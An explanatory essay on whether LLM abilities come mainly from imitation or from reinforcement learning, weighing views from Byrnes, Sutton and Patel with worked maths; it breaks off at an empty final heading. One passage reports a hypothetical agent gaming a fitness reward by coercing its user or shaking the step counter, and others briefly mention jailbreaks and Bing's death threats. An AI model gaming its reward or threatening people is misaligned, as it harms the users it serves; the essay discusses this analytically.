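# Imitative Learning versus Reinforcement Learning and Model-Based Planning as Sources of Power in Human Brains and Large Language Models

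## What do the two explanations claim?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text before it. LLMs now write software, prove theorems and hold long conversations, and researchers disagree about where these abilities come from. One explanation is that they come from imitation. Developers train the program on an enormous amount of text, most of it by people, until it writes what people would write. Human intelligence seems to need another explanation, since the people who invented writing and algebra had nobody to copy. The usual explanation is that brains learn from reward and punishment (food, pain, the approval of others) and use an internal model of the world to work out what to do next.

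Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI built on the same principles as the brain, is the main current advocate of comparing these two explanations. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, holds a related view and draws harsher conclusions about LLMs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in September 2025, thinks the two kinds of learning are much less distinct than Sutton claims. Problems that nobody has solved before are an important test, because a model that gets its skill from people should struggle where people have no skill to pass on.

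### Learning chess from records, from results and by looking ahead

A program that learns chess can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Suppose its developers have several million game records. They split the text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. A token is usually a word or part of a word, but here it might be one move. The program is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. At each point in each record, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the move the human actually played and adjusts the weights slightly to make that move more probable, regardless of who won the game. After enough repetitions, the network's probabilities track human play, and the developers can let it use them to pick its own moves.

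This is imitative learning, because the observed behaviour is the training target. In predictive learning, by contrast, the learner comes to expect a behaviour without learning to produce it. A spectator at a tournament may get good at guessing a grandmaster's next move and still play nothing like a grandmaster, whereas the program plays the move it guesses.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of making an LLM, applies this same procedure to a huge body of text. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of the question "What's the largest island in Indonesia?" A base model may respond with more trivia questions, because such a question is likely to appear on a quiz sheet. To get answers instead, developers usually then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate a smaller set of chosen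 examples.

A different program might get no records at all. It knows the legal moves, plays against itself, and receives a number at the end of each game: 1 for a win, 0 for a loss, a half for a draw. That number is the reward, and reinforcement learning (RL) is learning that changes behaviour according to it. The rule by which the program picks a move in a given position is its policy. (The imitator has a policy too. It got it from other people.)

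Reward in chess arrives late, perhaps forty moves after the blunder that decided the game. Most such programs therefore also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given position. Sutton describes how this helps in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). When a player takes an opponent's piece, the estimated chance of winning goes up, and the rise itself reinforces the move, long before the game ends. In symbols, with V(s) for the estimate before the move, V(s′) for the estimate after it and r for any reward received in between, the program learns from the difference

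δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

If the capture lifts the estimate from 0.5 to 0.7 and the game is still going, δ is 0.2. The program becomes more likely to make that capture in future and raises its estimate of the earlier position. Sutton, who invented the method, calls it temporal difference learning.

A program can learn all this and still play by something like reflex. In model-free learning, past reward teaches the program which moves tend to succeed, but it never works out what they lead to. To look ahead, a program needs a world model, which predicts what will happen, including what would follow from each possible action. In chess, the model combines the rules with a guess about what the opponent will do. In model-based planning, the program uses its model to follow several lines of play, compares where they end up, and chooses the best. The value function scores the positions where the program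 stops looking ahead. AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, combined self-play, a value function and look-ahead, and used no human games. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, credit it with fundamentally new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play both games.

LLM developers now add RL on top of imitation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes out its working, known as a chain of thought, and gives a final answer, and a program then checks the number or runs the code. This is like learning chess by solving mate-in-three puzzles that a machine marks. Nobody has to show the model a good solution at this stage, though it has already learned by imitating human text.

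### One question, two answers

Byrnes asks why an AI system would produce an output, "blah", that turns out to be one step in a competent plan for something impressive. Random output would practically never achieve that. For an LLM, he writes, 99% of the answer is that a person would have produced the same output "under similar circumstances". For a future AI that works like a brain, 99% of the answer is that "blah" is part of an explicit plan that the AI wants to carry out, and that it wants to do so ultimately because of present and past reward. He says the same of human brains. He counts small plans, such as moving an arm to scratch one's nose, as well as larger ones, such as studying chemistry to get into medical school.

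In chess, the imitator moves its knight to a particular square because people move it there, whereas a human player makes the move because she expects it to help her win. She wants to win because winning has felt good before.

The answer about LLMs rests on a peculiarity of pretraining that Byrnes calls "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". When the next letter in the training text is "a", training directly makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. He argues that brains don't work this way. Someone who watches another person speak learns to predict sounds and images, but to speak, she must send commands to her own mouth, and there is no straightforward way to translate the predictions into those commands. On his account, people copy one another because they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding because a friend she admires does it, and be put off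 if she sees a person she despises doing it.

Byrnes uses history to support the claim about brains. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he points out that humans invented farming, science, computers and rockets with a single brain design, not much changed since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. None of these inventions has any obvious connection with life on the African savannah, and no outside intelligence supplied examples. This is a good argument against treating imitation as the ultimate source of human knowledge, since someone had to invent these things before anyone could copy them. It is a weaker argument for reward and planning in particular, because we can't tell from history which algorithm the brain used. Byrnes himself stresses that nobody knows how the cortex, the brain's outer layer, works.

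Byrnes took the 99% from what he calls a "somewhat-made-up example" of how much each stage of training raises the chance of a correct proof, not from a measurement. It illustrates his view that later training mostly selects among patterns of behaviour that the model already learned in pretraining.

Byrnes also attaches caveats. "Similar circumstances" covers a lot of generalisation, because a model constantly receives inputs that nobody has written before and may extend human patterns in ways that no human would. His examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions, and the death threats that Microsoft's early Bing chatbot issued. The training text also includes a lot of fiction and raw data, so it is not a faithful record of human conduct. And the rule of thumb may stop being true if developers scale RLVR up far enough. Byrnes still thinks that "LLMs mainly get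 their capabilities from imitative learning" is the right place to start.

By July 2026 RLVR had become the most talked-about part of LLM training, and Byrnes restated the claim more narrowly. He now said outright that it would be absurd to deny that RLVR contributes importantly to what LLMs can do, since companies use it because it works. But he maintained that imitation, meaning pretraining and SFT together, explains far more of a finished model's ability. He accepts that RLVR's smaller contribution can still be what makes a model useful, since a tool that works nine times in ten is far more useful than one that works once in a thousand.

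In the restatement, Byrnes also counts training by plain imitation as RL if the model is copying chains of thought from another company's model that acquired its skill through RLVR. He therefore classifies a skill by how it was first learned, whatever algorithm later passed it on. By the same rule, one could credit most of an LLM's ability to the reward-driven brains that wrote its training text, which is close to his own view.

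### Sutton and Silver on experience

Sutton has spent his career on the kind of learning that Byrnes attributes to brains, and he wants AI to return to it. In April 2025, he and David Silver, a leading figure behind AlphaZero, argued that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human skills competently, but that imitation alone has not made AI better than people in many important fields and probably cannot. They wrote that good human data was running out and that it does not contain theorems or scientific breakthroughs that people have yet to discover. They proposed that AI learn from experience, the data an agent generates by acting and observing the results, because this data improves as the agent does.

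Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language that a computer can check. AlphaProof began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. Its RL algorithm then generated a hundred million more, and the program reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. The example gives some support to both explanations, because the program generated nearly all of the proofs itself but started from human ones.

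Silver and Sutton think the kind of reward matters as much as having one. When an expert rates an answer before anyone has acted on it, the agent cannot discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They would rather base rewards on consequences, such as a report from somebody who has eaten a cake instead of an expert's opinion of the recipe. Similarly, a chess coach who judges each move by eye might penalise a sacrifice that helps win the game thirty moves later, whereas a reward based on the game's result would not. Sutton, who plays chess himself, admires how AlphaZero gives up pieces for a better position that benefits it later.

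Reward is only a small part of what such an agent learns from. Sutton's standard design has four components: a policy, a value function, a perception component that summarises the current situation, and a transition model (his term for a world model). The transition model learns from everything the agent senses. The agent therefore learns a great deal by prediction, and uses reward to choose which predicted future to try to bring about. The same is true of the brain in Byrnes's contrast.

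Sutton was blunter in conversation with Patel than in the paper. He said that LLMs are about "mimicking people", not figuring out what to do, and that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He also said that they have no goal, and that without one, no output is right or wrong. He therefore rejects the common view that imitation gives a model a useful head start, or "prior", for later RL. He argues that prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and he sees no truth in the LLM setup to guess at. He added that imitation is not a basic process of animal learning.

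Patel objected that a model had by then won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and so seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton replied by making an exception for mathematics. He said that looking for a proof resembles ordinary planning, where a system can have a goal, whereas in the physical world a learner has to act to find out what its actions lead to. This exception makes it much harder to use mathematical discoveries as evidence for or against his view.

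### Patel's reply

Patel responded in October 2025 in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. His main objection is that Sutton treats imitation learning and reinforcement learning as opposites when they lie on a continuum. He writes that imitation learning is "just short horizon RL", in which each episode is one token long and the model receives reward in proportion to how well it predicted the true token.

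Algebra supports his claim. Let p be the probability the model assigns to the token the human wrote. Pretraining adjusts the weights to raise log p. If we treat the same token as a one-move game that pays 1 when the model outputs the human's token and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p, so an RL algorithm would also raise p. The logarithm changes the size of each example's update to the weights but not its direction.

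But the reward in this game is for resemblance. A chess program rewarded for guessing the master's move and one rewarded for winning are both formally doing RL, though only the second can learn that the master's move was wrong. So the algebra does not answer the objection that Sutton and Byrnes share, which is about where the target comes from.

Patel anticipates this reply and turns to a question he thinks matters more, which is whether imitation can help a model learn from ground truth. His argument here is stronger. RL from a final score needs some successes to reinforce, and a model that typed at random would never produce an Olympiad proof or a working application. Pretraining makes success common enough for RL to start working. Patel borrows the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of human data to fossil fuel. The supply will run out, but no civilisation could have gone straight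 from water wheels to solar panels. He also points to AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, which started from human games of Go and still became superhuman. He admits that AlphaZero, which started without human games, was better, and concludes only that the human games did not stop AlphaGo from surpassing people.

Patel also concedes that LLMs do not keep learning while in use, need vastly more data than a person does, and depend on a finite supply of it. If LLMs turn out to be the first AI with general human-level ability, he expects the systems those LLMs build next to follow Sutton's design.

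### Where Byrnes and Sutton part ways

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a response to Silver and Sutton's paper, Byrnes agrees with them that powerful AI will eventually consist of RL agents, more like MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, than like LLMs. He also thinks, as they do, that the abilities of present LLMs come overwhelmingly from human data.

Sutton and Byrnes disagree about what an LLM is. Sutton holds that a system without goals merely behaves, and he will not call it intelligent. Byrnes calls LLMs very impressive and tries to explain their competence. The two also focus on different abilities. Sutton told Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language a "small veneer" on top. Byrnes starts with what humans can do and squirrels cannot, such as founding companies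 and inventing sciences, and looks for the learning algorithm that makes it possible.

The sharpest disagreement is about safety. Silver and Sutton suggest that if a user asked an agent to "improve my fitness", the agent's reward could combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Byrnes replies that a capable enough agent could raise that score by forcing the user to exercise, or by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker. He thinks present LLMs are fairly benign because imitation gives them ordinary human decency along with human skill. Sutton wants to move beyond imitation quickly, while Byrnes hopes that attempts to build brain-like AI keep failing until somebody has a much better plan for making it safe.

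### Origin, operation and reach

A claim like "LLMs just imitate people" may be about where a capability came from, what the system computes when it acts, or what it could learn to do with more training. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and the chess programs show why the three should be kept separate.

The program that learned from game records got its skill from imitation. But a good way to predict a strong player's next move is to look ahead as that player does, so this training could in principle produce a network that plans. The program that learned from wins and losses might not plan at all if its developers used a model-free method. Someone who knows how either program learned still doesn't know how it picks a move, and can't determine from either fact how well it would play after ten times as much training.

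The Sutton interview has a clear example of the shift from computation to origin. Patel says that LLMs have good world models, which is a claim about what they compute. Sutton answers that copying people who have a world model is not building one, which is a claim about origin. Patel later complained that this defines "world model" by the process that supposedly builds one and ignores the abilities the term implies.

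Byrnes's 99% figure is also about where the power comes from, although the question "why did the AI do that?" could be read as asking about inner workings. His most provocative prediction, that LLMs will never scale to superintelligence, is about how capable LLMs can become. It does not follow from the 99% figure, and in *Foom & Doom 1* he says that he is stating this belief without arguing for it.

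He comes closer to an argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Continual learning is learning that happens during use and lastingly changes the learner, and most current AI systems lack it. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes the everyday symptom that a language model doesn't remember what a user explained in an earlier conversation. The model can use information from the current conversation, which researchers call in-context learning, but its weights stay fixed.

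Byrnes thinks forgetting is only part of the gap. People and programs like AlphaZero continually build new knowledge on what they learned earlier. He writes that no system of notes could replace the twenty years a 15-year-old would need to become a world expert. A model that imitates the expert copies what she does now, but not the process that made her able to do it. But he cautions against concluding from this that LLMs cannot reach superintelligence, and he leaves open whether developers could add a real continual-learning method to them.

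### Predictions about new problems

Byrnes derived two testable consequences in July 2026. To the extent that imitation powers LLMs, they should be competent mainly where there are human data and human concepts to learn from, and to the extent that RLVR powers them, mainly where a program can check the answer. He thinks both contribute, and that LLMs are best where both conditions hold. His example is debugging software, which people have written about extensively and where a test immediately shows whether the fix worked.

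Much of mathematics and programming meets both conditions, which makes it hard to tell the explanations apart. Cases that meet only one are more informative, such as a problem whose answer a program can check but whose solution lies far from anything people have thought about, or a subject with a rich literature in which no program can mark the answers. Some people expect verifiable rewards to be enough by themselves, however far a field lies from human thought. In July 2026, Byrnes considered that an open question and could recall no demonstration that they are enough.

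The prediction about brain-like learning comes from his argument on continual learning, and it is compatible with either of the others. A model could get its skill from imitation or from RLVR and still fail on problems that require developing a long series of new concepts, each building on earlier ones. Proving a new theorem does not necessarily test this, since the proof may need only an unexpected combination of old ideas.

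| Hypothesis | What competence on new problems should follow | Where models should do well | Where models should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation is the main source of ability | Human data and human concepts | Problems that yield to a fresh combination of ideas already in human writing | Problems that need ideas far from anything in human writing, even if a program can check the answer |
| RLVR is the main source of ability | Automatic checking | Any field with a reliable checker, however far from human thought | Fields where no program can score the result, even if people have written a great deal about them |
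| Open-ended discovery needs brain-like learning, which LLMs lack | How little new conceptual groundwork the problem needs | Problems that existing concepts can settle, including very hard ones | Long projects in which each new concept rests on others invented along the way |

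## How does predicting human text produce skilled behaviour?

Pretraining scores a language model only on how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" occur a thousand times in the training text. Seven hundred of the writers continue with "Canberra", and the other three hundred make the common mistake of writing "Sydney".

Each time, the network reads the text so far and computes a score for every token it knows. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The training algorithm then looks up the token the writer used and takes the negative logarithm of its probability. A token that the model considered likely costs little (0.11 for a probability of 0.9), and one that it considered nearly impossible costs a lot (4.6 for a probability of 0.01). The average over all N tokens of the text is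 the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it after reading everything before it. For the sentence about Australia, four possible models would have these average losses:

| Probability of "Canberra" | Probability of "Sydney" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.611 |
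| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.389 |

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data. If enough writers got a question wrong, a model that is almost certain of the right answer has a higher loss than one that gives the right and wrong answers equal probability.

The weight updates also move the probability of "Canberra" toward 0.7. When "Canberra" comes next, the algorithm raises its score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. When "Sydney" comes next, the algorithm lowers the score of "Canberra" in proportion to p. At p = 0.5, seven increases of 0.5 outweigh three decreases of 0.5, so p rises. At p = 0.7, seven increases of 0.3 cancel three decreases of 0.7. The model uses the same weights for every sentence, so each update also changes its other predictions, and a pattern that helps with many sentences gets many updates in the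 same direction.

To make the model write, developers stop the updates and draw a token at random from these same probabilities. The model says "Canberra" about 70% of the time and "Sydney" about 30%. The program adds the chosen token to the text, the network reads the longer text, and the cycle repeats. (If the developers always took the likeliest token instead, the model would always say "Canberra", which is one simple way for an imitator to beat the people it copied.)

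### Behaviour cloning

Roboticists have used the same method, called behaviour cloning, since the 1980s. To clone a driver, they record what she sees and how she steers, train a network to predict the steering from the view, and connect the network's output to the wheel. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the action's only effect is to add that token to the text.

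Training a network to imitate a driver requires a record of her steering. A roadside video would help the network predict where the car goes next, but it would not contain her steering commands. In text, by contrast, the tokens a reader sees are the same ones a writer has to produce, so a prediction can serve as an action without any translation. This is what Byrnes means by transmuting observations into behaviour.

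He argues that brains can't take this shortcut, because predicting a sound is different from commanding the mouth to make it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), an essay on artificial superintelligence, he writes that true imitative learning does not occur in humans or animals and is impossible for them.

This is compatible with brains doing a great deal of prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself. The essay calls this a very close, though not exact, analogue of next-token prediction. But a person can use a prediction in many ways. If Alice knows Bob well, she may be sure he is about to complain about the weather, and she can change the subject, agree with him in advance, or leave the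 room. A pretrained network that assigned the same complaint equal confidence would output it.

### Acting on a prediction can mislead the model

Predicting what an expert would do is not always a safe guide to action, because the expert may know something the record leaves out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert has been told which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

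When the expert chooses, the model correctly gives each box a probability of one half, then predicts a prize in box 1 once the expert opens it. If the model chooses instead, it picks box 1 at random and again predicts a prize with certainty, because the opened box held one in every record. The true probability is one half. The model treats its own random choice as evidence of what the expert knew, an error that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

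Something similar can happen when a model writes a confident sentence about a book that does not exist. In human writing, a confident sentence usually means the writer looked something up, so the likely continuation is more confident detail. Byrnes thinks "hallucination", the usual term for such inventions, suits base models well because their output resembles a guess about what their input would have been.

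To remedy this, Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about hidden facts, and learning only from their effects. They note that brains seem to do something similar. When the motor system issues a command, it sends a copy to the sensory system so that the brain does not mistake its own movements for outside events. This may be why people can't tickle themselves. The problem is also milder when the context reveals what the expert knew, for example because it includes the relevant document, since the model then has less need to guess.

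### What comes along with the words

Human text contains a lot of work in progress. A textbook solution sets out its steps in order, and a forum thread about a software bug records the guesses, the tests and the eventual fix. Being able to do algebra helps a model predict the next line of a derivation, so pretraining can teach more than the surface patterns that make prose fluent. Written steps also make hard problems easier to learn. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) cites theoretical work arguing that some tasks with many steps cannot be learned from questions and answers alone, but become learnable when the training text spells out each step.

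Goals and habits can carry over for the same reason. The next sentence of a letter from a tenant to a landlord depends on whether the tenant wants a repair or wants to leave, so a network that infers the aim from the opening lines will predict the rest better. Alice would treat that aim as a fact about somebody else, but when a language model writes the letter, the inferred aim shapes the model's own output. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects human-like desires, habits and beliefs to "come along for the ride" because they underlie the behaviour that the model copies. His argument does not establish how faithfully any given model reproduces them.

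The trained model need not resemble any actual person. A single set of weights has to fit text by physicists, novelists, spammers and children, and the context determines which of them the model sounds like. Training also tests the network only on contexts that occur in the text, and many rules would fit that text about equally well but give different results elsewhere. Given a chess position with nine queens on the board, a human player would stop and count attacks, while the chess imitator from the previous section would extend whatever pattern it happened to learn. Jailbreaks exploit this kind of difference between the model and the people it imitates.

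### Do small errors grow?

During training, the model always continues text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed how this kind of mismatch can make errors compound. Suppose a system trained on recordings of a human driver drifts slightly towards the kerb. The human never drifted there, so the recordings don't show how to get back, and the system's next error is likely to be larger.

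Suppose the imitator errs with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in situations the expert visited, and the task has T steps. If errors don't affect later steps, the expected number of errors is εT. In the worst case, the imitator errs at every step after its first error. A first error at step t then leads to T − t + 1 errors in total, and multiplying by ε and summing over all steps gives about εT²/2 expected errors. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected number of errors is 0.1 in the first case and about 5 in the worst case. Doubling the task's length doubles the first figure and nearly quadruples the second. To reduce this compounding, Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several rounds of interaction, gradually handing control from the expert to the learner. For text, the equivalent would be to ask people how they would continue a model's own flawed drafts.

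Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the quadratic bound is often too pessimistic for the logarithmic loss that language models use. They count whether the imitator and the expert ever disagree during a whole sequence, instead of counting errors step by step. Until their first disagreement, the two have been through exactly the same situations. The chance of any disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, and a low chance on the expert's sequences remains low on the imitator's own. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator's shortfall in expected reward is at most

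8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, n the number of expert sequences, and |Π| the number of policies the learner could have chosen. The length of the task does not appear.

Length can still matter through R. If a proof earns one mark for being correct, R is the same however long the proof is, but if every step earns its own reward, R grows with length. In that case, the number of examples needed can again grow with the square of the length if the expert varies what she does, as human writers do. Avoiding this dependence on length also requires that the policies share weights across steps, as language models do, and that one of the policies match the expert exactly.

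It is doubtful that LLMs meet the exact-match condition, since it is hard to believe that any network can represent everyone who wrote the internet. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that without an exact match, the trained model's error can grow in proportion to the length of the text, even when a much better model of the same kind exists, and that no training objective built by adding up per-token losses avoids this. Other methods could avoid it in principle, but for the simple class of models the team analysed, no efficient algorithm can remove most of the problem unless a standard assumption in cryptography is false.

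Experiments by Foster and colleagues fit this account. They trained imitators to control a simulated walker and to play an Atari game, and performance did not fall as the tasks were lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. A small language model that imitated another at closing nested brackets did perform worse on longer strings. They attribute this to the task itself, since longer strings need a more complex policy.

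Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured the effect in full-size LLMs. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and had the model keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. Without a chain of thought, even the best of the open models in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, they planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no less susceptible.

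We would expect this from an imitator, because a page of sums that already contains mistakes probably comes from somebody who will make more. But earlier mistakes did not affect models trained to write out a chain of thought. In a version of the task where the model had to do many additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a chain of thought, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over a hundred and GPT-5 over 2,100. So compounding error is a weakness of plain imitation, but it does not limit what systems built on top of imitation can do.

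### Does predicting text take more ability than writing it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting human text can require more ability than writing it, so a model trained on that text is not limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the line "8633, 89, 97" picked two primes and multiplied them. A model that reads "8633" and must predict what follows has to factor it, which is much harder, and for large enough primes nobody knows a practical way to do it.

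Less artificial text has the same property. Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, whereas a model that predicts the section would have to work out the result beforehand. A person can spend an hour writing a rap battle that the model must predict as it goes. People also make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires knowing a good deal about her. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do. He quotes Sutskever's remark that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow".

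The results section also counts against Sutton's claim that LLMs predict what a person would say and not what will happen, because predicting what someone will say when they report a measurement requires predicting the result of that measurement.

Yudkowsky's argument establishes that the loss keeps falling as a model's ability rises past the human level. This refutes the idea that human text imposes a ceiling by definition, but it doesn't show that training will produce such ability. Practically every task leaves room for superhuman skill, as one of his defenders remarked in the comments, and calculating digits of pi is an example. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT will not learn to factor large numbers. A network that can't find the factors can still reduce its loss by guessing numbers of about the right length, but after that there may be no small change to its weights that brings it closer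 to a factoring algorithm.

*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people with models on ordinary web text. People did worse than even GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019 that could not write competently over several pages. This supports Yudkowsky's view that prediction is a different task from writing, and a hard one for people. It also shows that a model can beat people at the task it trains on and remain far below them at most others. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that such a model may still be poor at planning, and that its lead may come partly from broader general knowledge.

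Byrnes raises a different objection, to Yudkowsky's comparison of the model to an actress who plays a less intelligent character and keeps her own thoughts to herself. Byrnes thinks this comparison assumes that the model predicts as a person does, first expecting something and then deciding how to act on it according to what she wants. Pretraining creates no such second step, because the expectation is already the output. Byrnes is right about the training procedure, but his objection doesn't establish what a network computes to reach its prediction, and the network could still represent more about a question than its answer reveals.

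The sentence about Australia is a small example of this. A network might learn both that the capital is Canberra and that three writers in ten get it wrong, and the second fact would help it predict which writers will make the mistake. Given the opening of a careless travel blog, it would write "Sydney", and a lower loss would only make it better at reproducing the mistake where writers would make it. To get the right answer reliably, developers have to supply a context in which a correct answer is likely, or train the model further.

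## How much information do imitation and reinforcement learning put into a language model?

In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token, whereas in RLVR it may write tens of thousands of tokens before receiving a single mark, right or wrong. In 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, and Dwarkesh Patel each quantified this difference. Byrnes uses their numbers to argue that LLMs get most of their ability from imitation.

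### Bits per token

Information is measured in bits. A learner that assigned probability p to an event gains −log₂ p bits when it learns that the event happened. This is 1 bit for the result of a fair coin toss, about 10 bits for a one-in-a-thousand event, and 0 bits for an event that was certain.

GPT-4 chooses among about 100,000 tokens, so an untrained network could gain at most 16 or 17 bits from seeing the next one. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimates that this drops to about 11 bits once the network knows how common each token is. Later in training, the network can guess most tokens from context, and the figure falls to about 3 bits, which Ord takes as typical of most of pretraining. As a rough check, he assumes that GPT-4 has 10¹² weights and trained on 10¹³ tokens, which would give the weights room for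 about 3 bits per token.

For RL, Ord starts with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a school mathematics contest. A later version used 23,000. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most 1 bit, so training on attempts of more than 10,000 tokens yields less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long software tasks, Ord guesses that a model needs around a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour and a half, which would yield less than a millionth of a bit per token.

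Patel's contribution was to point out that most attempts yield much less than 1 bit. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the mark is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If a model succeeds on 0.1% of its attempts, each success provides 9.97 bits of information, but successes happen only once in a thousand attempts, so they add just 0.00997 bits to the average. A failure is almost certain, so it provides only 0.00144 bits. The total is about 0.011 bits per attempt.

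| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Tokens per bit, at 10,000 tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 21,000 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 124,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 877,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.00018 | 55 million |

The information also arrives unevenly. At a success rate of 0.1%, a model needs about 88 attempts to gain one bit on average, but all 88 fail 92% of the time. This is why RL on language models starts from a capable base model and why developers try to pick tasks that the model can already solve fairly often. Self-play automatically keeps the success rate near 50%, because the program plays against an equal opponent.

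These figures apply to RL with one mark at the end, which is how developers mostly train LLMs, and not to RL in general. AlphaZero's look-ahead produced an improved set of move probabilities at every position, and the network trained to match them, so it learned far more from a game than who won. LLM developers can also get more out of an attempt. They can give marks for partial success, or have a person supply hints until the model succeeds and then train it on the transcript with the hints removed. (The second method is partly imitation.)

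Ord warns that all these numbers are upper bounds. A model may not absorb all the information it receives, and some of what it receives in pretraining, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, has very little value.

### Bits of selection

Byrnes infers from this arithmetic that even if RLVR took half of the training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. He adds that it would then account for about 0.01% of the change to the weights, unless the learning rates were very different. This second inference is doubtful because the usual algorithms raise the probability of every token in a successful attempt, so a single bit of reward can cause ten thousand small adjustments.

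He also has a way to divide the credit for a particular ability, which he calls "bits of selection". If a stage of training raises the chance of success from p to q, it contributes log₂(q/p) bits. His figures are invented. Suppose that a randomly initialised network would produce a correct answer with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, that pretraining raises this to 0.1%, and that RLVR raises it to 90%. Then

pretraining: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits

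RLVR: log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10 bits

Less extreme figures give a similar split. If the probability starts at 10⁻⁵⁰ and ends at 30%, pretraining contributes about 156 bits and RLVR about 8.

The length of the answer makes much more difference. A random network with 100,000 tokens to choose from has a chance of 10⁻⁵ of getting any given token right, and this number multiplies with every further token. If only one exact answer counts, and the other two probabilities stay at 0.1% and 90%, the split looks like this:

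| Length of the answer | Chance at random | Bits from pretraining | Bits from RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10⁻⁵ | 6.6 | 9.8 |
| 20 tokens | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 322 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 tokens | 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 16,600 | 9.8 |

For a one-token answer, RLVR gets the larger share. For a long proof its share is negligible, even though it improved the success rate by exactly as much. Most of the extra credit in the bottom row is for writing English and algebra instead of random tokens. A base model trained only on cookery books would earn a good part of it. (Many different proofs of a theorem are acceptable, which raises the chance at random, but nowhere near enough to change the pattern.)

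RLVR can also contribute more bits when problems are longer. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would solve the whole problem once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice is never. If RLVR raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time, and RLVR has contributed about 65 bits. Byrnes replies that such problems need long answers, so the random network's chance of success is also far lower than before. At 50 tokens per step, pretraining would contribute about 16,500 bits. Pretraining still contributes more than RLVR, but the ratio depends on how many tokens it takes to write a step down, which has little to do with how hard the step is to think of.

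### Readable reasoning

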